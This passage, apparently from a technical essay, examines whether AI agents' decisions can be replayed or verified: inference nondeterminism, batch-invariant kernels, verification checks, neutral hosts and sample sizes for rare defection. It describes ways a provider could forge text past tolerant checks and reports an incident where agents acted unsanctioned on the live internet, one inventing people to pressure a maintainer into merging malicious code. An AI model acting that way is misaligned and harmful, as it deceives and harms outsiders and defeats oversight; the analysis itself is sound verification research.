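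Prompt length can also mislead a tester. For one small model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching disturbed more than half of the positions in 256-token prompts but none in 512-token prompts. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 disturbed many positions, but a batch of 32 disturbed none. These patterns depend on how one kernel library happens to divide up the work. Someone who tested only the 512-token prompts would wrongly conclude that identical runs of the model always match.

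### From a near-tie to a different text

Suppose rounding changes each logit by at most a small amount ε. In the worst case, the leading token's logit falls by ε and the runner-up's rises by ε, so the leading token can lose its place only if it was ahead by at most 2ε.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this on a model with half a billion parameters. At 32,640 positions in ordinary text, they compared the token the model would choose when the text was run alone with the token it would choose when the text was run in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 positions (0.19%). In every case, the leading token was at most about 5% more likely than the runner-up. Only 4.3% of all positions were that close.

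Larger errors also occur. Yuan and colleagues show two BF16 runs that diverge at a choice between "know" and "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a logit gap of about 0.125. In the second, rounding eliminated that gap, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often such flips happen in five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It counted only positions where the texts had matched so far, and found flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps on mathematics and coding problems. In four of the models, the replacement was always among the three most likely tokens. The models' stored intermediate results stayed close to those of a reference run until the first flip, then suddenly moved far away. So the runs separate abruptly when a near-tie between tokens falls the other way, rather than drifting apart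 gradually over a long text.

Even with a low flip rate, two long runs will probably diverge. If flips are independent and happen at 0.3% of steps, two runs have about a 22% chance of still matching after 500 tokens. At 1.3%, the chance is about 0.1%.

In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two of the 1,000 answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

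All of the original answers began with the same 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The difference is unimportant here, but the proportions are worrying because, if the second option had been a defection, an agent run at temperature zero would have defected in 0.8% of its runs.

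### Hardware and number formats

Yuan and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how much the computing setup affects a model's output. They gave mathematics and programming problems to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. The researchers tested all 12 combinations of GPU type (NVIDIA's L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the test in three number formats: BF16, FP16 (also 16-bit, with more digits than BF16 but a narrower range) and FP32.

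The table gives results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy figures are standard deviations across the 12 settings, in percentage points. The length figures show how many tokens the answer to a given problem typically varied by.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
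| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is about the same as the 9.1 points expected if a model got each of the 30 problems right or wrong on the toss of a coin. Greedy decoding was supposed to remove chance from the test, but for this model it left about as much as there could be. These figures are rough because there are so few problems, which may be why FP16 looks worse than BF16 for the second model.

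On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the same DeepSeek-Qwen model produced diverging texts for over 90% of problems in BF16 but only 2.2% in FP32. FP32 keeps more digits, so its rounding errors are smaller and rarely change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that this relationship is almost exact. BF16 keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. Each extra digit halves the step between neighbouring numbers, so a BF16 step should be 2³ = 8 times as large as an FP16 step, and an FP16 step should be 2¹³ = 8,192 times as large as an FP32 step. The smallest logit errors they measured had these ratios. When they compared the three formats on one GPU, they counted 320 changed choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

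A simulation that uses a different number format from the real run will often produce different output. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts got different greedy outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. Alice therefore needs to know Bob's number format as well as his prompt and weights.

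Yuan and colleagues also found that token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. The effect of batch size is less clear. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in smaller batches, but Fu and colleagues saw more in larger ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no change in the typical error between batches of 2 and 64. The effect probably depends on the particular kernels.

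### Caching and expert routing

A model normally caches intermediate results for the tokens it has already read so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Thinking Machines Lab explains how this cache can change the order of addition. Suppose a kernel works through a text in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens are in the cache when 48 new ones arrive. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens would fit into four blocks, so the kernel would group the numbers differently when adding them.

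This could easily affect a simulation. If Bob's robot is halfway through a long negotiation, Alice might paste the whole transcript into a copy and let it continue. The real robot read the same messages one at a time, with a cache, so its logits may differ slightly from the copy's.

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's many subnetworks, or experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a small rounding error can send the token to a different one, and the resulting change may be much larger than the original error. *Variational Routing* (2026) added random noise to a model's internal values just before the router and found that small amounts sharply changed which experts were selected. The experiment shows that routing is sensitive to small changes, but because the noise was artificial, it doesn't measure how often rounding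 changes the selection.

Routing can also make requests affect each other directly. In some designs, each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, so tokens from different requests compete for places. *ToolTweak* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Puigcerver and colleagues that mixture-of-experts models are not deterministic for an individual text. This competition doesn't seem to have mattered in the Feynman test, because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model and its answers became identical once the kernels were batch-invariant.

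### Changed wording and changed decisions

Most of these studies compare texts, but two different texts can lead to the same action. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes variation in wording from variation in what an agent does, such as which tool it calls or whether it issues a refund. Whether Bob's robot says "Queens" or "New York City" matters to Alice only if it affects whether the robot cooperates.

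The most direct evidence on changed decisions comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which tested whether batching alone can make a model switch between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. All the tests used greedy decoding, and the first covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. An automatic scorer flagged many apparent switches, but a manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 candidates. Most of the others were refusals in different words. After this correction, Kadadekar estimates that batching changed about 0.16% of decisions.

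If that rate applied to cooperation, about 1,600 in a million greedy encounters would end in a different action from the one Alice saw in her simulation. This is more than the 1,000 defections that the sampled policy would produce if it defected once in a thousand runs. But the estimate comes from small models and a single reviewer. In a larger comparison of 15 models, scored automatically, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. The models whose text changed most under batching also changed their decisions most.

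Kadadekar also reran 55 of the candidates on one GPU. Twenty-two switched again with ordinary kernels, and none did with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused the switches, at least on that system.

Longer outputs leave more room for a decision to change. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports how many answers switched between right and wrong when the same prompts ran under different server loads. On short classification tasks, the largest difference between two runs was 0.7% to 1.5% of answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models solve step by step, it was 9.8%.

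Agents that use tools can also take different actions across identical runs at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task. The runs shared their first 93 tokens, then diverged and made different first tool calls, and only one solved the task. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared 180 pairs of greedy runs on identical prompts, and 100 pairs matched exactly. In some of the others, one run left out the proper format for a tool call or used the tools differently. These differences are consistent with rounding errors, but the study did not isolate the cause.

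A pass-or-fail score can hide such changes. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical agents five times on each task. In 38 sets of runs, the agents placed different medical orders but got the same verdict every time, which was a fail in 36 sets. Some of these agents used sampling, so rounding was not the only source of variation.

None of these studies had an agent choose between cooperating with another agent and defecting. The refusal results are probably the closest substitute, since refusing or complying is also a choice between two actions.

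### Losing exact replay and changing the defection rate

Rounding errors affect greedy and sampled policies quite differently. In the earlier example of a single-token policy that defects once in a thousand runs, the logit for "cooperate" is ahead by 6.9. In the BF16 measurements by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, a typical error in the gap between the top two logits was about 0.08, and only one in a thousand was larger than 0.375. Errors of this size would not make a greedy version of the policy defect.

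A policy that gives "cooperate" a probability of 51% has a logit gap of only 0.04, and an ordinary BF16 error is enough to make its greedy version defect. How often this happens depends on the mix of batch sizes on Bob's server. Alice can't work out that rate from the model's probabilities, and it could change from week to week with traffic.

Identical runs are more likely to differ when an agent reasons before acting, because a near-tie between tokens anywhere in its reasoning can lead it to a different conclusion. A large gap between the top two candidates for the last token does little to prevent this.

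At positive temperature the policy's choices already vary between runs, and rounding only alters their probabilities slightly. If a rounding error shifts the gap between the logits for "defect" and "cooperate" by δ, the odds of defection change by a factor of exp(δ/*T*). Suppose *T* = 1 and the policy is expected to defect 1,000 times in a million encounters. A shift of 0.1 toward defection raises that to about 1,105, and the same shift toward cooperation lowers it to about 905. If the two directions are equally common, the average is 1,005.

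Fu and colleagues measured these changes in probability directly by running four models on four types of GPU, in batches of 2 to 16 requests, and repeating each configuration 50 times. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The logits varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or not, but the softmax makes the resulting change in probability depend on the probability itself. At *T* = 1, a small logit shift δ changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1−*p*)δ. A shift of 0.1 therefore changes a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.001 by only about 0.0001.

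That is only partly reassuring about rare defection, because a change of 0.0001 is still a tenth of a defection rate of 0.001. Low temperatures also magnify the errors. If a policy defects at a rate of 0.001 when sampled at *T* = 0.1, the same shift of 0.1 moves its total over a million encounters from 1,000 to about 2,700 or 370, depending on the shift's direction.

Alice does lose the ability to replay runs exactly, whatever the temperature. Suppose she simulates each encounter with the seed that the real robot will use, but rounding makes half of the real runs diverge from their simulations early on. In those runs, the shared seed no longer helps her predict the action after the divergence. The policy's overall defection rate is still one in a thousand.

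| In a million encounters | Exact replay | Half of the replays diverge | Separate seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defections | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real defections after a cooperative simulation | 0 | about 500 | 999 |

So rounding matters a lot if Alice wants to predict what the robot will do this time, but much less if she wants to know how often it defects. She can estimate that rate from many runs with different seeds, and it hardly matters whether any of them could be repeated exactly.

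Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They also sampled answers at *T* = 0.7, using six combinations of batch size and GPU count. With 64 answers per AIME'24 problem in BF16, the standard deviation of average accuracy across the six settings was between 0.2 and 0.9 points for the four models. They interpret this as extra variance caused by limited precision, but drawing 64 fresh answers to each of 30 problems could by itself produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points. The results are therefore what we would expect if rounding only changed which random answers were drawn, without making the models better or worse.

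This test measured accuracy, and correct answers are far more common than one-in-a-thousand defections, so it can't rule out a modest change in the rate of a rare event. Such a change would matter most if rounding tended to push models in one direction. Kadadekar's greedy tests showed no consistent direction. Across the 15 models, 159 decisions switched from complying to refusing and 81 switched the other way, but in a separate test that varied which requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 switches were towards the unsafe answer.

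## Can inference be made repeatable, and can the other party check it?

Engineers can make identical runs of a model match exactly if the software and the type of chip stay the same, though the model runs more slowly. To replay a decision by Bob's robot, Alice would also need everything that went into it, including weights that Bob may want to keep private. If she can't replay it, she or an auditor can still check whether a text plausibly came from the model Bob names.

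### Batch-invariant kernels

Most steps in a model treat each number separately and give the same result in any batch. Thinking Machines Lab therefore had to change only the steps that add up many numbers, which are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Each new kernel adds in a fixed order, even when another order would be faster.

Normalisation rescales a token's internal values to keep them from growing or shrinking too much between layers. In this step, the order of addition changes only when there are fewer tokens than cores and the kernel splits each token's sum between several cores. A batch-invariant kernel can leave the spare cores idle instead, which adds little time because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

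For matrix multiplication, a kernel divides the result into tiles. A 1,024 by 1,024 result has 64 tiles of 128 by 128, so 44 cores on a 108-core chip would be idle. An ordinary kernel may then split the sums within each tile, or switch to different tile sizes or hardware instructions. The lab instead fixed one configuration for all matrix sizes. *Notes & Learnings* (2025), a programmer's commentary on the lab's code, describes how core 0 always computes tiles 0, 108, 216 and so on, while unneeded cores stay idle. The fixed kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard one.

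Attention is the step in which each token draws information from earlier tokens, so it also needs sums over the length of the text. An ordinary kernel may split a long text into pieces so that several cores can share the work. It might split 6,000 tokens into six pieces of 1,000 on a quiet server and not split them at all on a busy one.

The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece and lets the number of pieces vary. With a size of 2,048, a text of 6,000 tokens always has pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904 tokens, and adding more text leaves the first two unchanged. If the kernel always used six pieces instead, the boundaries would move as the text grew, and a token's sums could depend on whether the model processed it alone or together with later text.

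The lab also made the model write new tokens into its cache before attention starts, so the kernel reads old and new tokens from a consistent layout. In principle, Alice can then paste in a whole transcript and get the same logits as a robot that read it message by message.

These kernels made all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt identical. In one speed test, the Thinking Machines Lab version took 42 seconds to do what ordinary vLLM did in 26.

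### Support in SGLang and vLLM

LMSYS built these kernels into its inference engine, SGLang, and reported an average slowdown of 34% with two of the three attention libraries it supports. The slowdown with the third was 45% to 55%. The 34% isn't directly comparable to the lab's 62% because the two figures come from different engines and workloads.

SGLang needed a further fix for long prompts, which it processes in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the first chunk holds all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other. The second prompt is then cut 144 tokens into its second attention piece, and the position of the cut depends on the first prompt's length. SGLang's deterministic mode ends each chunk at a piece boundary instead.

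SGLang's deterministic mode also works at positive temperature, because it computes the Gumbel noise from the seed with a hash function. In tests of 50 trials each on Qwen3-8B, ordinary inference produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced the same output every time for a given prompt. The mode did not support mixture-of-experts models at launch, but SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example with one.

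vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still lists that engine's mode as a beta. An earlier release, according to vLLM, required NVIDIA's H-series or B-series chips. The mode now also runs on somewhat older NVIDIA chips and on some AMD and Intel ones, and the tested models include large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. If several GPUs share a model, they have to add their partial results together, and vLLM now fixes the order of that addition too. An exception remains for models with unusual internal dimensions, but none of the tested models has them.

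Some common ways of speeding up inference make exact repetition harder. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which changes how many tokens the large model processes at once. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), a list of planned work, says that supporting speculative decoding "might be hard". A programmer's blog post, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that compares outputs with and without speculative decoding in batch-invariant mode. The test fails intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 chip and passes on other hardware.

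Alice could use either engine today for an open-weight robot. She would still need Bob to switch on the same mode for the real run and accept the slower speed.

### Higher precision and wider margins

Batch-invariant kernels make rounding errors repeatable but don't remove them. Yuan and colleagues instead make the errors so small that they rarely change a token. Running everything in FP32 does this, but takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 but still does the arithmetic in FP32.

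On MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of the DeepSeek-Qwen model's answers diverged with LayerCast, not far above the 2.2% in full FP32. FP32 also kept most answers the same across two types of GPU, which batch-invariant kernels aren't designed to do. But FP32 doesn't guarantee identical answers, and Yuan and colleagues did not test models above 70 billion parameters.

Suppose 2.2% of Alice's seeded replays diverged before the robot made its decision. In a million encounters with a policy that defects once in a thousand runs, about 22 defections would follow a cooperative simulation, compared with 999 if the seeds were separate.

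Another option is MarginGate, a system by Chu, Zhou and Zhang that limits the extra computation by recomputing a token only if the top two logits are close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that on Llama-3.1-8B it restored identical texts by recomputing 18.6% of the steps.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train the near-ties away. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ · max(0, *m* − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

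Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two highest logits, λ sets the weight of the penalty and *m* is the desired gap between them. The penalty is zero if the gap is at least *m*. They set *m* to twice the rounding error that only one position in a thousand exceeded, to allow for errors in both logits.

They trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K problems and compared its greedy answers when run alone and in a batch of 32. After ordinary fine-tuning, 53.8% of answers diverged, compared with 38.1% with the penalty, but the penalty also lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips happened at gaps as large as before, since training doesn't change the hardware's rounding errors. A model trained on GSM8K also showed no improvement on programming problems.

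This method takes little compute after training, but it seems a poor fit for cooperation. It changes the policy, so earlier tests of the robot no longer apply. The penalty also widened the small gaps between logits and narrowed the large ones, and the median gap fell from 6.25 to 6.0. If the gap between "cooperate" and "defect" in the single-token example shrank by the same 0.25, the sampled policy would defect about 1,280 times in a million encounters instead of 1,000.

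### Replaying a decision on another machine

Exact repetition across different hardware remains unsolved in general. Karvonen and colleagues note that batch-invariant kernels give identical results only if the model, inference software and device stay the same. Different chips run fastest with different tile sizes and instructions, so the fastest fixed order of operations on one may be slow or unavailable on another. Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, need a separate library of batch-invariant operations, which vLLM-Ascend's *Batch Invariance* also describes as a beta.

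Nondeterminism in inference comes from engineering choices more than from floating-point arithmetic itself. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same operations on an Apple chip, batching did not change the results, even without special kernels. This doesn't show that the Apple chip's logits would match an NVIDIA chip's.

To replay a decision by Bob's robot exactly, Alice would need:

- the robot's weights, in the same number format
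- its full context, including hidden instructions, earlier messages, tool results and today's date
- the sampling code, with its temperature and cutoffs
- the seed, and the point in the random sequence at which the run starts
- the same inference software and kernels, with the same settings
- the same type and number of GPUs

Bob could give her most of this if he wanted to, but he may be unable to supply the context in advance. A robot that looks up a price just before it decides will see a price that nobody knows yet. The simulated robot also can't have read a message reporting how its own simulation ended. And a company is unlikely to hand its weights to a rival.

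### Checks that tolerate rounding errors

Suppose instead that Bob runs the robot himself and publishes the text. A checker with a trusted copy of the model can feed the complete text through it and measure how far the results differ from Bob's claim. The checker might be an auditor who has promised to keep the weights private. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the copy can process all the tokens at once rather than one by one.

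Such checks are needed in practice. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. Providers also make honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

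One kind of check compares the model's internal values. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It records the largest values because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. Each record takes 258 bytes. The checker recomputes the values and rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent (the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

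In honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels, at most 28 exponents differed. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and using another model changed at least 125. The method raised no false alarms and missed no changes in these tests. Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing errors from the same tests, so this result is less impressive than it sounds, but the gap between 28 and 67 is still reassuring. They expect small prompt changes and slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

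A more serious weakness is that the records don't show how the text was chosen. Bob could write a cooperative answer by hand, run the genuine model over it and submit the resulting internal values. Karvonen and colleagues make this objection to all checks of this kind, including one of their own.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, builds on the seeded token-by-token comparison that they used to measure agreement between models. It scores how far the token that Bob claims falls short of the checker's own choice, labelled "best":

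score = (ℓ_best + T·G_best) − (ℓ_claimed + T·G_claimed)

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same and small if they differ only because rounding changed the choice between nearly tied tokens. A large score suggests that something other than rounding caused the difference. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues measure accuracy with a statistic called AUC, which equals 1 if every altered sample scores higher than every honest one. For models with 4-bit weights, AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting a compressed 8-bit cache took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the averaged score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the checker used the same setup as the provider, but not when they pooled honest runs from different GPUs.

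Most of these comparisons allowed at most 1% of honest samples to fail. If Bob tampers with one encounter in a thousand, a 1% false alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every real case. Alice should probably investigate a failed check before treating it as a defection.

A checker may still catch a single forged decision. Suppose the policy answers with one token and prefers "cooperate" by 6.9, and Bob replaces its answer with "defect" and blames rounding. If the checker accepts scores of up to 0.375 as rounding errors, this excuse works only for seeds whose noise brings "defect" within 0.375 of winning, which is about one seed in 2,200.

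Bob has more freedom if the robot reasons first. Suppose that 1% of positions are close enough for rounding to decide between two tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens then contains about ten such positions, so Bob can choose from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, any of which could pass as honest. If those versions behaved like independent runs of a policy that defects once in a thousand runs, he would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one defection. The versions share the same noise, so the real chance may well be lower. But a tolerant check, unlike exact replay, still gives back some of the freedom to search that an agreed seed was meant to remove.

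Cryptography offers a much stronger check in theory. A zero-knowledge proof would let Bob prove that he ran the computation correctly without showing Alice the weights. But for a model with 13 billion parameters, Ong and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds per token to produce the proof and 803 seconds to check it. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and 19 days to check.

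### From the checked run to the real one

If Bob's simulation passes a seeded check, Alice has good evidence that the agreed model, with the agreed prompt and settings, produced that text. But she learns nothing about what Bob will run in the real encounter, because he could pass every check with a cooperative robot and then send a different one.

She could demand a check of the real run too, but its result would arrive after the robot had acted. A late check still helps if Bob has something to lose, such as a deposit or future business. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on computers its developers did not control, relies on this kind of incentive. Validators can check a random selection of outputs, and the computers' owners don't know which ones will be checked, so they risk a penalty whenever they cheat. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without a deposit, Bob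 would have nothing to lose if a later check caught him.

Checking that a text came from the agreed model also does not show that a robot is trustworthy. A policy that defects once in a thousand runs will pass the check on every run, including the one where it defects, because the agreed model did produce the text.

### A neutral host

Many of these problems are easier to solve if neither party runs the robots. Suppose Alice and Bob each send a robot to a host they both trust. Each robot decides whether to keep $1 for its owner or donate $3 to the other owner, as in the dollar version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The host runs both robots on one machine, with the same software and one request at a time. It can reuse the seed, and neither owner has to show the other any weights.

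If the host runs Bob's robot twice with identical inputs, it should get the same action both times. Alice then has pure-strategy simulation without a matching GPU of her own. The host could also run the joint simulation that Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse, but watching it changes the agents' context, so the real run no longer repeats it exactly.

Alice and Bob now have to trust the host, which could leak the weights, accept a bribe or be hacked. The arrangement also covers only what happens on the host's machine. If Bob's robot cooperates there and is then sent back to Bob to carry out the deal, Bob can replace it on the way.

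The host can avoid that problem by holding both owners' money, running Bob's robot once and treating the output as Bob's final decision. If the robot donates, the host transfers Bob's $3 and releases Alice's donation. If it keeps the money, Alice's robot keeps hers too. There is no later run to predict, so the computation doesn't need to be repeatable, and Alice doesn't need to know which model produced the decision.

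The policy that defects once in a thousand runs would still defect about 1,000 times in a million encounters, but Alice would never donate in those encounters. If she had instead run a fresh simulation before each encounter, she would have donated in about 999 of them and received nothing. Bob also has a reason to send a robot that donates, since he gets $3 if it does and $1 if it doesn't.

Strictly speaking, this is a conditional payment rather than simulation-based cooperation. It works only if the host can carry out the whole action, such as a transfer of money or a signature. A promise to keep a secret or to maintain a shared system for a year can't be completed inside one checked run, so Alice still has to judge from earlier runs how often the robot will defect.

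## How many sampled runs are needed to bound the chance of rare defection?

If Alice runs Bob's robot 3,000 times and it cooperates every time, she has good evidence that it defects in fewer than one run in a thousand. Ruling out lower rates takes proportionally more runs, and no number of runs can show that the robot never defects. This inference assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble the real encounters and that Alice recognises a defection when she sees one.

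### Runs without a defection

Suppose the robot defects with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that it cooperates in all *n* runs is (1−*p*)^*n*. For the policy that defects once in a thousand runs, this is 90% for 100 runs and 37% for 1,000, so passing a test of either size does little to rule out defection at that rate.

Alice needs enough runs that a robot with an unacceptable defection rate would probably defect at least once. The usual convention lets such a robot slip through 5% of the time. Setting (1−*p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

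*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1−*p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Observing no defections in *n* runs rules out defection rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1−*p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Defection rate to rule out | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Clean runs needed (99% confidence) |
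|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The cost depends mostly on how long each run is. If the model costs $10 per million tokens and each run takes 2,000 tokens, a run costs two cents. Alice can then rule out a rate of 0.1% for about $60 and a rate of one in a million for about $60,000. For a long task that takes the robot a million tokens, the same two tests cost about $30,000 and $30 million. Some methods try to estimate very low rates from fewer runs, but they need further assumptions or more access to the model.

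The 95% describes how often the test catches bad robots. It isn't the probability that this particular robot is good, which also depends on what Alice knew beforehand. Suppose 99 of every 100 robots on the market defect at a rate of 0.1% and the other never defects. If Alice tests each of them with 2,995 runs, about five of the 99 will pass, along with the good one. About 83% of the robots that pass are therefore bad, even though the test caught about 95% of the bad ones.

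### Runs with some defections

If the robot defects *x* times in *n* runs, the best single estimate of its defection rate is *x*/*n*. To find the range of rates that fit the result, Alice can use a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower limit *p*_L is the rate at which *x* or more defections would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit *p*_U is the rate at which *x* or fewer would:

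Σ_{*i*=*x*}^{*n*} C(*n*,*i*) *p*_L^*i* (1−*p*_L)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.025

Σ_{*i*=0}^{*x*} C(*n*,*i*) *p*_U^*i* (1−*p*_U)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.025

C(*n*,*i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* runs end in defection. A computer can solve both equations quickly. If the robot never defected, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/*n*. The upper limit is higher than 3/*n* because the method allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

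The intervals are wide when defections are few. Three defections in 3,000 runs give an estimate of 0.1%, but the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. In a million encounters, that could mean anywhere from about 200 to 2,900 defections.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published the following month, seven models made 122 runs, and in 10 of those an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

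Alice would also want to count runs in which an agent harms outsiders to finish its task, and the arithmetic is the same even though this incident was not a Prisoner's Dilemma. AISI attributes one of the 10 runs to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine for Mythos 5, which leaves none for the other five models.

| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
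|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| Other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The top row isn't much use to anyone dealing with one particular model, because its figures would be different if AISI had run Mythos 5 more or less often. The bottom row is also limited evidence about any one model. If the five models shared the 44 runs about equally, each had around nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 34%.

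Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Some of the 10 runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one did.

### Turning away a good partner

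Alice could accept a bad robot, but she could also reject an acceptable one. Suppose she would be content with a robot that defects on average once in a thousand runs. If she runs it 3,000 times and rejects it after any defection, she has a 95% chance of rejecting it, since the chance of 3,000 clean runs is only 5%. A longer test makes this mistake more likely, and with 10,000 runs she would almost certainly reject the robot.

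Factory inspectors face the same problem when they test a sample from a large batch of parts. They choose an acceptance number *c* and pass the batch if the sample contains at most *c* faulty parts. Alice can likewise accept a robot if it defects in at most *c* runs. For 3,000 runs, the table compares the robot she would be happy with, which defects 0.1% of the time, with one she wants to avoid, which defects 0.5% of the time.

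| Defections allowed | Chance of rejecting the 0.1% robot | Chance of accepting the 0.5% robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.00003% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 12% |

Allowing up to six defections keeps the chance of each error below 5%. This works because the two defection rates are far apart, with the good robot defecting about three times on average and the bad one about 15. If Alice wanted to avoid a rate of 0.2% instead, the bad robot would defect only about six times on average and would pass the test more often than not. She would then need many more runs to tell the two robots apart.

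Suppose instead that a defection rate of 0.1% is already too high. Alice can still allow a few defections, but to keep the chance of accepting a robot with that rate at 5%, she needs about 4,740 runs if she allows one defection and 7,750 if she allows three. These longer tests reject good robots less often. A robot that defects in 0.02% of runs fails the zero-defection test of 2,995 runs about 45% of the time, but fails the 7,750-run test that allows three defections only about 7% of the time.

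Alice has to choose the number of runs and the acceptance number before the test starts. The percentages no longer hold if she raises the acceptance number after seeing a defection, or if Bob can ask for a fresh test whenever his robot fails. A robot that defects 1% of the time passes the 299-run test on one attempt in 20, so Bob would need about 20 attempts on average to pass. This resembles his search for a favourable seed, except that he needs a lucky set of runs instead of one lucky run.

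### One encounter or a million

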